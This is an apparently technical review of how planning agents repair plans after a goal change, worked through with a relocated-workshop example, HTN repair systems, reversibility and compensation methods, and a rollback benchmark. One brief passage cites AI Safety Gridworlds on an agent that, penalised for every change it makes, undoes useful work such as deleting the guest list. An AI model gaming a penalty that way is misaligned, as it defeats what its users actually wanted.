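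3. **Lunch and projector.** The two Lyon orders no longer support anything in the goal, so the agent removes them.
4. **Missing conditions.** Nothing yet provides the room, the tickets, the directions, the lunch or the projector. The agent adds five steps: book a room in Marseille, exchange the tickets, email the guests, order lunch and hire a projector.

Finally, the agent orders the steps. The email, the lunch, the projector and the schedule need an address, so they have to come after the booking. The badges can be printed at any time. The result is the seven-step edited plan whose plan distance was seven.

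Resa would not choose this plan. Under its cost scheme, dropping the Lyon catering costs 1, while ordering it costs nothing. The Lyon caterer would still take the order, so a plan that orders catering for an empty room in Lyon counts as closer to the original. The same is true of the plan that uses the all-in-one Marseille hotel.

| Plan | Old steps dropped | New steps added | Cost under Resa |
|---|---|---|---|
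| Seven-step repair | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Seven-step repair, plus both Lyon orders | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Hotel plan | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Hotel plan, plus all four old steps | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The optimal plan books the hotel, pays for a second lunch and a second projector in Lyon, and prints a second set of badges. This plan meets Resa's definition because the goal specifies only what must be true at the end and doesn't rule out a second lunch. Unnecessary steps like these do less harm after a disruption, when most of the old steps still serve the goal. After a goal change, many of the old steps may be useless even though they can still be carried out.

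The method of van der Krogt and de Weerdt has a milder version of this problem. Five steps are missing whether or not the Lyon orders stay in the plan, so an accurate estimate of the remaining work gives no reason to remove the orders. With either method, an agent whose goal has changed should first delete the steps that no longer support anything, as in the hand repair, or count the actual effort of carrying out each step.

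### Reusing a search when the destination moves

Route-finding programs can reuse the results of an earlier search without keeping any of the old route. Suppose a program has stored a lower bound *h*(*s*) on the distance from each junction *s* to the old destination, and that the bounds for any two places never differ by more than the distance between them. If the destination moves to *t*, the distance from *s* to *t* must be at least *h*(*s*) − *h*(*t*). For example, if *h*(*s*) is 30 km and *h*(*t*) is 4 km, *s* is at least 26 km from *t*. The program can use these new bounds to ignore unpromising roads and still be sure of finding the shortest route. The bounds become less useful as the destination moves further from the old one.

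SHERPA applies LPA\*, a related route-finding algorithm, to planning. SHERPA returns to an earlier point in the original search and continues from there. But van der Krogt and de Weerdt point out that it works only when some steps have become unavailable, so it can't handle a changed goal.

### Repairing a hierarchy of tasks

In *hierarchical task network* (HTN) planning, the agent starts with a task instead of a condition to achieve. It has a library of recipes, called *methods*, for breaking tasks into smaller ones. "Hold a workshop" might become "get a room," "get the guests there" and "feed the guests," and "feed the guests" might become "choose a caterer" and "place an order." The result is a tree whose root is the top-level task and whose leaves are the steps the agent will carry out. When something goes wrong, a plan-repair algorithm can rebuild one branch and leave others alone.

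SHOP-FIXER (Goldman et al., 2020) records causal links as it builds its task tree. If an unexpected event makes a condition false, SHOP-FIXER uses the links to find the first step or task that needed it, then replans the task directly above from the new state. It leaves completed steps unchanged. If no alternative works at that level, it moves further up the tree. Replanning a task discards the existing plans for later tasks under the same parent, which may still be usable.

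Goldman and colleagues proved that, under their definition of repair, SHOP-FIXER returns only valid repairs and finds one if one exists. In their tests, it took much less time than replanning. The repaired plans were also closer to the originals, by a measure based on how well two plans compress together as text. Unlike plan distance, this measure accounts for the order of the steps.

*Implicit Dependency Detection for HTN Plan Repair* (Zaidins, Roberts and Nau, 2023) describes IPyHOPPER, which doesn't use causal links. Its methods are ordinary Python code, so the program can't read their preconditions in advance. When a step fails, IPyHOPPER replans the task above it and then simulates the rest of the plan. If a later step fails in the simulation, it repairs that step the same way and continues.

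Zaidins and colleagues illustrate this with a 12-step plan in which step 7 fails. IPyHOPPER replaces it with two new steps and finds in simulation that steps 8, 9 and 10 still work, but step 11 fails because it needs something step 7 would have produced. IPyHOPPER then replaces step 11 as well. Its predecessor, IPyHOP, would have thrown away everything after step 7. On three standard domains, IPyHOPPER cut computing time by 34% to 41% compared with IPyHOP. In a simulated contest for robot submarines, it also did less planning, but its plans were less efficient to carry out.

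A hierarchy can also contain obligations that the state of the world doesn't show. Höller, Bercher and colleagues, in *HTN Plan Repair via Model Transformation* (2020), give the example of a car that owes a toll for each stretch of road it uses in a city centre and pays on the way out. The recipe for driving a stretch therefore includes a later payment. The driver plans to use three stretches and make three payments, but finds the next road closed after the first stretch. A planner starting afresh from there produces a detour with three stretches and three payments, so the car uses four stretches in total but pays for only three.

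Höller and colleagues require a repaired plan to start with the completed steps and to be a proper breakdown of the original top-level task. Their method, which *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* calls REWRITE, makes numbered copies of the completed steps and forces the planner to use them first, in order. The last copy also produces the unexpected change in the world. An ordinary HTN planner then solves the rewritten problem. REWRITE does not try to keep the rest of the old plan. In the driving example, the driver pays four tolls under the resulting plan.

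The three systems thus differ in what counts as a repair. Suppose a task consists of steps *a*, *b* and *c*, and *c* becomes impossible after the agent has completed *a* and *b*. Another recipe for the task consists of *a′*, *b′* and *c′*. SHOP-FIXER and IPyHOPPER can treat the first attempt as a failure and start the task again, giving *a*, *b*, *a′*, *b′*, *c′*. REWRITE rejects this sequence because no recipe produces it.

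*HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* proves that IPyHOPPER can produce every repair that SHOP-FIXER can, and some others. SHOP-FIXER is more limited because it checks the preconditions of recipes as well as steps. REWRITE can produce some repairs that neither of the others can, because it can reinterpret the completed steps as part of a different recipe.

The same paper tested the systems on 70 problems from three domains, with 50 random disruptions per problem and a five-minute limit per repair. On satellite-scheduling problems, SHOP-FIXER and IPyHOPPER repaired every plan, while REWRITE repaired 60% to 85%. Many of REWRITE's failures came from its definition of repair. If an instrument lost its calibration just before an observation, the other systems calibrated it again, but REWRITE could not because no recipe allowed two calibrations in a row.

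On the rover problems, IPyHOPPER was generally faster but did less well on large problems. It repaired 36% of the plans for problem 20, the last and nominally the largest, while SHOP-FIXER repaired all of them. Most of IPyHOPPER's failures there were timeouts, whereas when REWRITE failed, it had usually proved that no plan met its definition of a repair. On Openstacks, SHOP-FIXER and REWRITE repaired every plan and IPyHOPPER failed on a few. REWRITE was often the slowest of the three, but the researchers had to write their own version of it and caution against reading much into its speed.

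All these tests used disruptions, and none of the three systems accepts a changed top-level task. Goldman and colleagues left goal changes out of SHOP-FIXER partly because they had no good way to measure the size of a goal change. They also worried about creating unrealistic test problems, since the standard planning language doesn't record which facts must always hold in a domain. Zaidins and colleagues define repair as finishing the same task after an interruption. IPyHOPPER starts repairing a plan when a step fails, so a goal change such as moving a workshop to Marseille doesn't trigger it.

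REWRITE requires the original task by definition. Even if that task were replaced with "hold a workshop in Marseille", every completed step would still need a place in the new tree. A sensible recipe for a workshop in Marseille wouldn't start with booking a room in Lyon, so the planner would find no solution unless someone had written recipes that allow for abandoned bookings.

Höller and colleagues note that an older hierarchical method, Kambhampati and Hendler's from 1992, did assume a change in the problem itself, including the goal. The planner used a hierarchy of tasks to build the plan but still defined the goal as a set of conditions, so a new goal didn't require a new top-level task.

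## Which completed steps still serve the new goal?

A completed step still serves the new goal if it left behind something that the goal or a later step requires. An agent can check this mechanically if its plan records what each step was for. Planning researchers have used such records since the early 1970s, and have also developed tests for finding steps that no longer have a purpose.

### Triangle tables

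In *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) stored each of a robot's plans in a *triangle table*. A supervising program called PLANEX used the table during execution to decide which part of the plan the robot still had to carry out.

A triangle table has a column for the starting facts and one for each step. It also has a row for each step and a final row for the goal. Each cell lists the facts that the column's step produced and that no other step has deleted by that point. Marks show which of these facts the row's step needs. Here is a triangle table for a three-step workshop plan, with the marked facts in bold.

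| | Starting facts | Collect diets | Book a room | Order lunch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect diets | **email addresses** | | | |
| Book a room | **payment card** | list of diets | | |
| Order lunch | **payment card** | **list of diets** | **address**, room booked | |
| Goal | | list of diets | address, **room booked** | **lunch arranged** |

Reading down a column shows what a step's results are for. The list of diets is used only for ordering lunch. After that it still exists but is no longer needed. Each bold entry outside the first column is a causal link from an earlier step.

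To decide whether the robot can continue from a given step, PLANEX checks a group of facts called the *kernel*. These are the marked facts in that step's row and the rows below it, counting only those that were true at the start or were made true by earlier steps. The kernel for "order lunch" contains the payment card, the list of diets, the address and the booked room. If all four facts hold, the agent can finish the plan from there, no matter how they became true.

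PLANEX checks the goal's row first and works upwards, so it skips any step whose results already exist. Fikes and colleagues imagine a robot that plans to push a box under a window and climb on it. If another box is already there, PLANEX uses that box and goes straight to the climbing step.

A new goal changes the marks in the last row, which affects the rest of the table. Fikes and colleagues had a procedure for a closely related task, extracting only the steps of a stored plan that produce certain results. In their example, a planner wants two results of a seven-step plan, and both exist by the end of step 6. The procedure drops step 7 and erases the marks in its row. It then checks the columns from last to first. If a column has no marks, the procedure deletes that step and erases the marks for its preconditions in the step's row, because those preconditions are no longer needed.

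The procedure deletes step 4 because it contributed only to the old final state, and step 3 because it contributed only to that state and to step 7. It deletes step 1 because that step served only to make step 4 possible. Steps 2, 5 and 6 remain. The procedure has to work backwards because step 1 can't be identified as useless until step 4 has been deleted.

### Validation structures

Kambhampati and Hendler (1992), in *A validation-structure-based theory of plan modification and reuse*, applied the same idea to partly ordered plans built from a hierarchy of tasks. Their version of a causal link, a *validation*, has four parts:

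⟨*E*, *n*ₛ, *C*, *n*_d⟩

A link records that effect *E* of the source step *n*ₛ satisfies condition *C* of the destination step *n*_d. The starting state counts as a step with only effects, and the goal as a step with only conditions. The set of all these links, called the *validation structure*, explains why the plan works.

Recording the effect and the condition separately is useful when a requirement changes slightly. Suppose the agent has booked a room with 30 seats to satisfy the condition "the room holds 20 people." If the user raises the number to 25, the room still satisfies the new condition.

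A goal change can leave a plan with *unnecessary* validations, which support conditions that nobody wants any more, and *missing* validations, where a new condition has no support. In Kambhampati and Hendler's example, a plan stacks block A on B and B on C. If the user no longer wants A on B, the link from that stacking step to the goal is unnecessary. If the user wants A on D instead, a validation for the new goal is also missing.

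The PRIAR system deletes each unnecessary validation link, then removes any parts of the plan that no longer have a use. The links that led into those parts are then unnecessary too, so PRIAR repeats the process. The check takes polynomial time.

PRIAR keeps any part of the plan that has at least one use left, which can produce silly plans. Kambhampati and Hendler describe a traveller who plans to catch a flight and to buy a newspaper at the airport. If the traveller no longer needs to fly, the pruned plan still includes the trip to the airport, just to buy a newspaper. This is a problem only for steps not yet carried out, since a traveller who has already bought the newspaper can still read it.

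### Working backwards from the new goal

Since the results of completed steps outlast the old goal, the agent has to sort them. It can do so as follows:

1. List every condition of the new goal, including those the user didn't repeat, such as the date and any spending limit. Promises to other people belong on the list as well, which is possible because Talamadupula and colleagues express them as conditions.
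2. Check whether each condition already holds. If it does, find the completed step that produced it and mark that result as needed.
3. If a condition doesn't hold, choose a step that would achieve it and add that step's preconditions to the list. Return to the previous instruction until every condition either holds now or has a step that will supply it.
4. Compare the unmarked results with the list. Look for results that contradict a condition and for results that the agent could convert into something on the list.

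The agent can stop tracing as soon as it reaches a fact that already holds. For example, the new goal requires the guests to have kept the day free, and they already have. They did so because of the invitations, which gave the address of a room that the agent chose using its notes on Lyon venues. Although a chain of causal links connects those notes to the guests' plans, the guests would still keep the day free if the agent deleted the notes. PLANEX's kernels similarly contain the facts that must hold now, without recording how those facts came about.

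Which results are worth keeping depends on the steps the agent chooses for the conditions that don't hold yet. The agent can exchange the guests' Lyon tickets if they will travel to Marseille by train, but it has no use for the tickets if it hires a coach. Nebel and Koehler showed that there is generally no quick way to decide what to keep before planning, so the agent should sort the results against a draft of the new plan and check them again if the draft changes.

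### Testing whether a step is redundant

Tracing causal links can credit a step the plan doesn't need. Suppose a venue provides a projector and the agent later hires another one. The causal link runs from the hiring step because it is the most recent source of a projector, even though the venue's projector would have been enough.

In 1992, Fink and Yang defined three standards for whether a plan's steps serve its goal, and Salerno, Fuentetaja and Seipp restate them in *Finding Minimal Plan Reductions Using Classical Planning* (2025). A plan is *backward justified* if a chain of causal links connects every step to the goal. It is *well justified* if removing any single step would make the plan fail. It is *perfectly justified* if removing any group of steps would make it fail.

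Salerno and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot arm that has to put block B on block A. The plan is to pick up C, stack C on D, pick up B and stack B on A. The arm can hold only one block at a time. If the robot skips picking up C, it can't stack C on D. If it skips stacking C on D, its arm is full and it can't pick up B. The plan is well justified because removing any single step would break it, but the robot could skip both steps involving C and still reach the goal.

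A method called *action elimination* detects this. Fink and Yang proposed it, and Nakhost and Müller later rediscovered it in *Action Elimination and Plan Neighborhood Graph Search* (2010). The method deletes a step, then deletes every later step that has become impossible. If the remaining steps still reach the goal, it keeps the deletions. Otherwise, it restores the steps and tries the next one. In the example, deleting "pick up C" also deletes "stack C on D," and the other two steps still work.

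For a plan with *n* steps and at most *p* preconditions per step, the running time grows in proportion to *n*² × *p*. The method is fast, but it can leave unnecessary steps in the plan, and its result can depend on the order in which it tries to remove them. For example, if a plan achieves the same condition in two ways, the method removes whichever it tries first, even if the other takes more time or resources.

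Action elimination can leave too many steps, as shown by an example from Salerno and colleagues, restated here as a set of bookings. The agent's plan is to book a package that includes a room and lunch, cancel it, book a room separately, hire a projector and order lunch separately. Action elimination first deletes the package booking, and the cancellation with it. The other three steps reach the goal and none of them can be removed, so the method stops. But booking the package and hiring the projector would have been enough.

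Finding the smallest sufficient set is hard because steps can overlap in what they supply. Suppose one booking covers the room and lunch, another covers lunch and the projector, and many others overlap in similar ways. Choosing the fewest bookings that cover everything is the *set cover* problem, which is NP-complete. Even deciding whether any group of steps can be removed is NP-complete, because some steps can be removed only together and the number of possible groups grows exponentially with the number of steps.

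These are worst cases, and real plans are often manageable. Salerno and colleagues turn the question into a new planning problem. The planner goes through the old plan in order and either keeps each step at its usual cost or skips it at zero cost. The optimal solution is the lowest-cost version of the old plan that still works. Their methods handle plans of more than 3,000 steps within a few seconds.

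Planners designed for speed can produce plans with many redundant steps. In one planner's plans for a data-network domain, half the steps were redundant. An agent should therefore not assume that a completed step was useful even for the old goal.

### Sorting the workshop steps

To check whether a completed step still serves the new goal, the agent can test whether the plan would work without that step's result and any remaining steps that need it. If the plan would no longer reach the new goal, the step still serves that goal. Otherwise, the agent also has to check whether the result interferes with the plan, because the first test can't distinguish a harmless leftover from a harmful one.

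The results of completed steps fall into four groups. A result is *needed* if it supplies a condition of the new goal or of a remaining step. It is *harmless but useless* if it neither supplies nor contradicts any such condition. It is *in conflict* if it contradicts one, and *partly usable* if it can supply one after some change.

| Completed step | Group | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Collect names and diets | Needed | The badges need the names and the lunch order needs the diets |
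| 2. Compare Lyon venues | Harmless but useless | No step in the new plan uses the notes |
| 3. Book a venue | In conflict | The user wants to pay for one room, and this one is in the wrong city |
| 4. Buy train tickets | Partly usable | The agent can exchange them for tickets to Marseille |
| 5. Email invitations | Partly usable | The guests have the right date but the wrong city |
| 6. Draft the agenda | Needed | The final schedule is based on it |

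The Lyon booking conflicts with the new goal only because the agent's full statement of that goal includes the condition that the user pays for only one room. Without that condition, the booking would be as harmless as the notes, since an empty room in Lyon doesn't prevent the workshop from taking place in Marseille. Whether cancelling the booking is worth the cost is a separate question.

The agent should sort individual results as well as whole steps. The invitations, for example, gave the guests both a date and a city. The date is still needed, because the guests have kept that day free. The city conflicts with the new goal, and a guest who doesn't hear about the change will travel to Lyon. If the agent withdrew the invitations entirely, the guests might make other plans for that day.

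The train tickets are partly usable only if exchanging them is better than buying new ones. If the train company refuses exchanges, the tickets no longer serve the new goal and can only be refunded.

### What causal links leave out

A finding can be true and still reflect the old goal. The notes on Lyon venues remain accurate after the workshop moves to Marseille, and a formal planner will ignore them because no step in the new plan has them as a precondition. An agent that reads its notes as text could still use them wrongly. For example, it might have noted that rooms near the station are cheapest, which is true of the Lyon venues it compared but may be false in Marseille. A causal link records that a fact supplied a condition, but not why the agent looked for that fact or what it left out of the search because of the old goal.

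Causal links also miss any dependency that a step's description omits. Suppose the agent set the workshop to start at 10:30 because the morning train reaches Lyon at 10:00. The draft agenda then depends on the city, but the plan shows this only if "draft the agenda" lists the train times as a precondition. Otherwise, the agent will correctly classify the agenda as needed but copy a start time chosen for the Lyon train into the Marseille schedule.

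Agents built on language models usually keep no causal links at all, which is a more basic problem. Kambhampati and Hendler note that a program can rebuild the links of an existing plan in polynomial time, at least for simple kinds of steps. But the program needs to know each step's preconditions and effects, and a language-model agent usually has only a log of messages, actions and results. The reason for a step may be explicit in the log, implied or missing, so the agent has to infer what each step was for.

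Such an agent can still apply the deletion test informally by asking which condition of the new goal would fail if a result disappeared. It can easily work out the answer for the guest list, and it can also work out that the schedule needs a start time. But unless it wrote down the train's arrival when it chose 10:30, it can't tell from the log that this particular time depended on Lyon.

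## Which completed steps must be undone, and what does undoing cost?

A planner given only the goal conditions for a workshop in Marseille will not cancel the room already booked in Lyon, because cancelling it doesn't help achieve any of those conditions. The resulting plan is valid, but the user still pays for the empty room.

### Clean-up as a goal or a cost

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which presents small test environments for learning agents, points out that people usually want a goal achieved within limits they don't mention. Someone has to add each such limit to the planning problem, either as a condition of the goal or as a cost.

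A goal condition such as "the agent holds no room in Lyon" forces the planner to include a cancellation. *Handling abort commands for household kitchen robots* (2024) takes this approach for robots told to stop partway through a chore. It distinguishes dropping a task, which involves no clean-up, from aborting it. After an abort, the robot's goal is to leave the kitchen in a stable state, and a planner works out the steps from the current state, so nobody has to program a separate procedure for every moment the order might come.

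The drawback is that if the venue refuses cancellations, the planner will find no plan, even though the workshop could still take place in Marseille. Attaching a cost to skipping the clean-up makes it a soft goal, like the commitments in the warehouse experiment. The penalty for leaving the room booked is 450 euros, the refund the user gives up.

An agent deciding whether to undo a step should consider the effects on other people as well as the user's money. *Be Considerate* (2021) proposes that agents weigh how their actions affect the wellbeing and agency of others. For example, cancelling a venue booking may be worthwhile even when it's too late for a refund, because the venue can then rent the room to someone else.

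However, penalties should apply only to particular leftover effects that somebody would mind, not to every difference the agent has made to the world. *AI Safety Gridworlds* warns that an agent penalized for every difference may achieve its goal and then restore things to how they would have been without the agent. In the workshop example, it might delete the guest list.

### Compensation

Database researchers met a similar problem in the 1980s. A database normally handles a group of operations as a *transaction*, which takes effect completely or not at all. It usually locks the records involved until the transaction ends, so a transaction that lasts for hours holds up everyone else. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting a long transaction into a series of short ones, *T*₁ to *T*ₙ, which they called a *saga*. Each short transaction *T*ᵢ has a compensating transaction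 *C*ᵢ. If the saga has to stop after *T*ⱼ, the system undoes the work in reverse order:

*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ⱼ, *C*ⱼ, …, *C*₂, *C*₁

Compensation doesn't necessarily restore the earlier state. Suppose a flight has 80 reservations and a saga adds one. By the time the saga has to cancel, other customers have brought the total to 95. The compensating transaction must subtract one, leaving 94. If it reset the total to 80, it would wipe out the other customers' reservations.

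A compensation can also fail, for example because of a programming error. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest preparing an alternative or asking a programmer to fix the fault. They also allow a program to record *save-points*, so the system needs to undo only the work since the last one.

A saga without save-points must either finish or have all its completed steps undone, because a partial result may be useless. For example, a family that needs five seats has no use for three. After a goal change, however, much of the finished work may still be useful.

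*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) applies compensation to language-model agents whose users change a request midway. It sorts actions into four classes.

| Class | What undoing involves | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| No effect on the world | Nothing | Reading a file, searching the web |
| Reversible | An exact inverse | Creating a file, which the agent can delete |
| Compensable | An action that leaves an acceptable state | Booking a ticket, which the agent can cancel for a fee |
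| Irreversible | No compensation, or only at a prohibitive cost | Deleting the only copy of some data |

Zhai and colleagues call the first class "idempotent," which is misleading because an idempotent action can still change the world. Setting a thermostat to 20 degrees, for example, changes the setting but is idempotent because doing it twice has the same result as doing it once.

They conclude that the reversibility of an agent's actions limits its flexibility. If a compensable step conflicts with the new request, no planner can avoid the cost of compensating for it, and if an irreversible step conflicts, the agent can't fully satisfy the request. This follows from the definitions. In practice, better tools, such as a booking service with free cancellation, can reduce costs that better planning can't.

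### Finding out whether a step is reversible

The same kind of action can be reversible in one setting and not in another. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state must exist, the agent must have the authority to write it back, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. A draft agenda on the agent's own disk can meet all three, but the same draft in a folder shared with the guests may not, because a guest may already have read it.

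Waghmare and Sufi tested ways for an agent to undo its edit to a file after a person has also edited that file. Restoring a saved copy brought back the original text but erased the person's work every time. A *three-way merge*, which compares the saved copy with both later versions, removed only the agent's change when the edits were in separate paragraphs. When the edits were on the same line, it left the file unchanged so that a person could resolve the conflict.

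Even people who know the definitions find it hard to assign classes. Waghmare and Sufi used a five-level scale to label 536 software tools that agents can use. Sufi then reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Of the 148 ratings, 75 matched the original labels and 67 were more pessimistic. The sample included all 31 tools originally labelled as exactly restorable, but the review gave only two tools that rating. An agent that trusts such labels may discover too late that it can't undo a step.

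*Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming* (2021) defines an action as *reversible* if the available actions can undo all its effects. It is *uniformly reversible* if the same sequence of actions undoes them regardless of the state in which the agent acted. Painting a wall white may be reversible, but not uniformly, because the colour to restore depends on what was there before.

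In *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) ask whether an agent can reverse an action within a cost budget *k*, and whether it can be sure of doing so when actions have uncertain outcomes. In their example, a shopping agent orders the item in its cart. Returning a shipped item costs 10 units, and every other action costs 1.

If the order hasn't shipped, the agent can cancel it, search for the item again and put it back in the cart, at a total cost of 3. If the order has shipped, the total is 12. But the item may sell out while the agent is adding it to the cart, in which case the agent has to search again. This could happen any number of times, so there is no upper limit on the cost of a guaranteed reversal.

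Canonaco and colleagues require the agent to return to its state before the order, with the item in its cart. A goal change often requires less. If the user no longer wants the item, the agent can stop after cancelling or returning it, at a cost of 1 or 10. Exchanging a train ticket may likewise be enough for the new goal, even though it doesn't restore the state before the purchase.

The stricter definition is more useful for judging undoing itself. If the agent cancels the room in Lyon and the user then changes their mind, the agent will have to book the room again, and another customer may have taken it by then. The agent should therefore check that Marseille has a suitable room before cancelling the one in Lyon, if the refund deadline allows.

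### Abort procedures

*Belief-desire-intention* (BDI) agents choose ready-made plans from a library based on their goals and information about the world. *Aborting Tasks in BDI Agents* (Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues, 2007) gave these agents a systematic way to clean up after an abandoned task. In its example, a software assistant helps an employee, Alice, submit a conference paper. The assistant obtains an internal paper number and asks Alice's manager to clear the paper for publication. Alice then finds that she can't attend the conference.

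If the assistant just stopped, the company would keep a paper number that nobody needed and the manager might go on reviewing the request. Thangarajah and colleagues attach an *abort method* to each plan, which in this case cancels the number and withdraws the request. They stress that aborting isn't the same as undoing. The manager has already seen the request, so the assistant can only send another message.

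Aborting a task is different from failing at it. A failure starts with one step and spreads up to the tasks that contain it, and the agent may try another way because the task still needs doing. An abort starts with a task that nobody needs any more and spreads down to its sub-tasks. Each sub-task must finish its clean-up before the parent task starts its own.

However, the abort spreads only to sub-tasks still in progress. If the manager has already approved the paper when Alice withdraws, the clearance sub-task is complete and its abort method won't run. The programmer has to put the clean-up for completed sub-tasks in the parent plan's abort method, as Thangarajah and colleagues do for the paper number. In the workshop example, the train ticket purchase is complete, so a clean-up procedure attached only to that purchase would never run.

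An abort method can call further tasks, but a programmer still has to write one for each plan that needs it. Thangarajah and colleagues contrast this with earlier work by Unruh and others, who attached *compensation goals* to tasks. These goals specify what the clean-up should achieve and let the agent choose the steps. Compensation goals suit a changed request better, because the best way to deal with 20 tickets depends on the new plan. Yorke-Smith, Harland and colleagues later combined aborting with suspending and resuming, so the agent can avoid a clean-up if the user is likely to return to the task.

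Language-model agents rarely have a rollback mechanism. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found one in only 27 of 435 works. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, by Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), describes a system that logs every tool use and pairs actions with ones that compensate for them, such as "book flight" with "cancel flight." When a step fails, RAC retries it, then looks for an alternative. If neither works, it compensates for all the logged steps, starting with those that depend on others.

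RAC responds to errors, and a goal change usually causes none. It also assumes that a tool with no known compensation has no side effects. That is harmless for a web search, but it also applies to irreversible payments, the steps that most need attention. Perera and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may need further work.

### Rolling back to the earliest conflict

Zhai and colleagues offer a simple rule for deciding how much to undo, called *earliest-conflict rollback*. When the user changes the request, the agent proceeds as follows:

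1. It goes through the completed steps in order and looks for the first compensable or irreversible step that conflicts with the new request. A language model judges each candidate.
2. It undoes that step and everything after it. It reverses the reversible steps, compensates for the compensable ones and uses a fallback procedure for the irreversible ones.
3. It removes everything since that point from its working record and plans the remaining work from the current state of the world.

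If the agent finds no conflict, it undoes nothing and carries on under the new request. The published procedure undoes steps in the order the agent took them, whereas a saga starts with the most recent. Reverse order is safer because, for example, an agent that has created a folder and then put a file in it may have to delete the file before the folder.

Zhai and colleagues prove that this rule is optimal under certain assumptions. Suppose the agent has completed *n* steps and keeps the first *k*. The cost of adapting is

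cost(*k*) = compensation for steps *k* + 1 to *n* + work wasted in steps *k* + 1 to *n*.

The proof assumes that neither part gets smaller as the agent undoes more steps. It also assumes that the kept steps suit the new request if none of the compensable or irreversible ones conflicts with it. If the first conflict is at step *i*, the agent can keep at most *i* − 1 steps, and the cost is lowest when it keeps exactly that many.

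The argument is sound, but it covers only the choice of rollback point. If six steps are complete and the third conflicts, the agent can keep none of them, the first, or the first two, but not the first two and the last two.

The obvious alternative is *selective undoing*, in which the agent undoes only the conflicting steps and any later steps that depend on them. All of these come at or after the first conflicting step, so rollback would undo them too. If costs add up and none is negative, selective undoing never costs more than rollback, and it costs less whenever a later step is worth keeping. The formula also leaves out the cost of the remaining work, which may be higher after a rollback because the agent has more to redo.

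In the workshop example, the first conflict is the booking in step 3.

| Completed step | Class | Earliest-conflict rollback | Selective undoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Collect names and diets | Reversible | Keep the list | Keep the list |
| 2. Compare Lyon venues | No effect | Keep the notes | Keep the notes |
| 3. Book a venue | Compensable | Cancel and lose 150 euros | Cancel and lose 150 euros |
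| 4. Buy train tickets | Compensable | Refund and lose 600 euros | Exchange, or refund and lose 600 euros |
| 5. Email invitations | Compensable | Tell guests that Lyon is off, then invite them again | Send one correction with the new address |
| 6. Draft the agenda | Reversible | Delete it | Keep it |

With refunds, both approaches lose 750 euros, but only rollback deletes an agenda that the new plan needs. Rollback also compensates for completed steps before it plans, so the agent may refund the tickets before finding out whether it could have exchanged them on better terms. For the same reason, its first email to the guests can't include an address in Marseille.

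The user has paid 1,800 euros for the old bookings, and cancelling would return 1,050 of them. The other 750 euros can't be recovered either way, so they are not a reason to keep the bookings. The agent should cancel each item whose refund is worth more than the item would be in the new plan.

One advantage of rollback is that the agent doesn't need to know how later steps depend on earlier ones. Selective undoing can preserve a hidden mistake in the agenda, such as the 10:30 start chosen for the Lyon train, while rollback deletes the whole agenda. But this protection covers only steps after the first conflict. If the agent had drafted the agenda before booking the room, rollback would have kept the agenda and its mistake.

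### What StreamBench measured

Zhai and colleagues tested rollback on StreamBench, a set of simulated tasks in which an agent plans an event, arranges a trip or publishes a report. The tasks have 12 to 15 steps, and the user changes the request partway through. The main experiment had 1,008 runs, 144 for each method, and used DeepSeek-V3, a language model from 2024. Another instance of a DeepSeek model scored the results from 1 to 5, based on the emails, bookings and payments as well as the agent's account.

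| Method | Quality | Wasted steps | Total steps | Tokens (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the change from the start | 3.79 | 0 | 18.0 | 77.1 |
| Restart | 3.17 | 11.41 | 30.2 | 116.6 |
| Earliest-conflict rollback | 3.07 | 0.78 | 27.6 | 136.8 |
| Carry on with the new request | 2.78 | 0 | 28.2 | 137.0 |
| Ignore the change | 1.99 | 0 | 22.9 | 110.0 |

Rollback and restart produced work of similar quality, and the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Rollback threw away far fewer completed steps but didn't save computation. It took only slightly fewer steps in total and used 17% more tokens (the units of text a language model reads and writes) than restart.

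The waste is small in large part because the user's message arrives immediately after the agent's first compensable or irreversible step, and Zhai and colleagues wrote each message to contradict that step. Rollback therefore has about one step to undo and no later steps that it could wrongly discard, so we can't tell from the main experiment how rollback compares with selective undoing.

In a separate test, Zhai and colleagues varied when the change came. When it came after all the compensable and irreversible steps, rollback wasted an average of 2.10 steps and restart wasted 7.67. But this test used a mock program in place of a language model, so it shows how far each method rolls back but little about the quality of a real agent's work.

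The results also depend on the type of change. In this table, a restriction is a tighter limit, such as a maximum budget, and a priority shift changes the order of the work.

| Type of change | Rollback | Restart | Carry on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 3.60 | 3.34 | 3.63 |
| Restriction | 2.72 | 2.93 | 1.92 |
| Revision | 2.93 | 3.08 | 2.72 |
| Retraction (cancelled requirement) | 2.94 | 3.46 | 2.80 |
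| Priority shift | 3.11 | 3.22 | 2.93 |

For additions, carrying on worked as well as rollback, presumably because the agent could meet many of the new requirements without removing anything. Carrying on did badly on restrictions, where the agent had already broken the new limit and left the result in place. Restart scored higher than rollback on four of the five types. Its lead was largest on cancelled requirements, possibly because rollback keeps earlier drafts that still include the cancelled item, while restart discards them. Each figure comes from only about 30 runs, so the smaller gaps may be due to chance.

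The case for rolling back rather than carrying on is weaker than it looks from the overall averages. Zhai and colleagues also break down the scores by the share of the agent's tools that have no effect or are reversible.

| Share of such tools | Rollback | Carry on |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.70 | 3.70 |
| 75% | 3.06 | 2.78 |
| 50% | 2.84 | 2.96 |
| 25% | 2.92 | 2.92 |

Carrying on either ties or wins at three of the four levels. These figures also don't fit its overall average of 2.78, which would require nearly every run to have been at the 75% level. The two sets of results must cover different runs, or one contains an error.

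The ranking changed with other models too. With Claude Haiku 4.5, restart scored 2.48, while rollback scored 2.07, about the same as ignoring the user's change (2.08). With GPT-4o-mini, rollback beat carrying on by only 0.03 points. All these models are well behind the best agents of late 2026, which may be better at replanning after a rollback or at noticing for themselves what needs to be cancelled.

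All the tools were also simulated, so venues always accepted cancellations on the stated terms, and no guests had booked hotel rooms.

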